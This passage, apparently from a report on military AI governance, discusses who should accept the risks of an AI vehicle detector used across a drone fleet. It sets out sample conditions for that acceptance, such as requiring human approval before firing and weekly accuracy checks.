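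The more damage the whole fleet could do, the more senior the person who accepts the risk should be. If 1,000 small drones carry the same model, a junior officer who accepts its weaknesses for one drone effectively accepts them for all. The supplier can report its test results and can decline to sell, but it usually can't know the consequences of missing a target in a particular battle. The commander can judge those consequences but may know little about how the model fails, so both should write down what they know before anyone accepts the risk.

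The standard requires officials to accept a risk again if experience shows that it is higher than they thought. A written acceptance for the vehicle detector might let it send drones for a closer look on any road, but forbid it to fire without a person's approval or when the link is down. It might also require a minimum share of alarms to be correct, with someone checking a sample each week. If the unit moved to a front where the enemy used different decoys, the acceptance should lapse until someone had tested the detector there.
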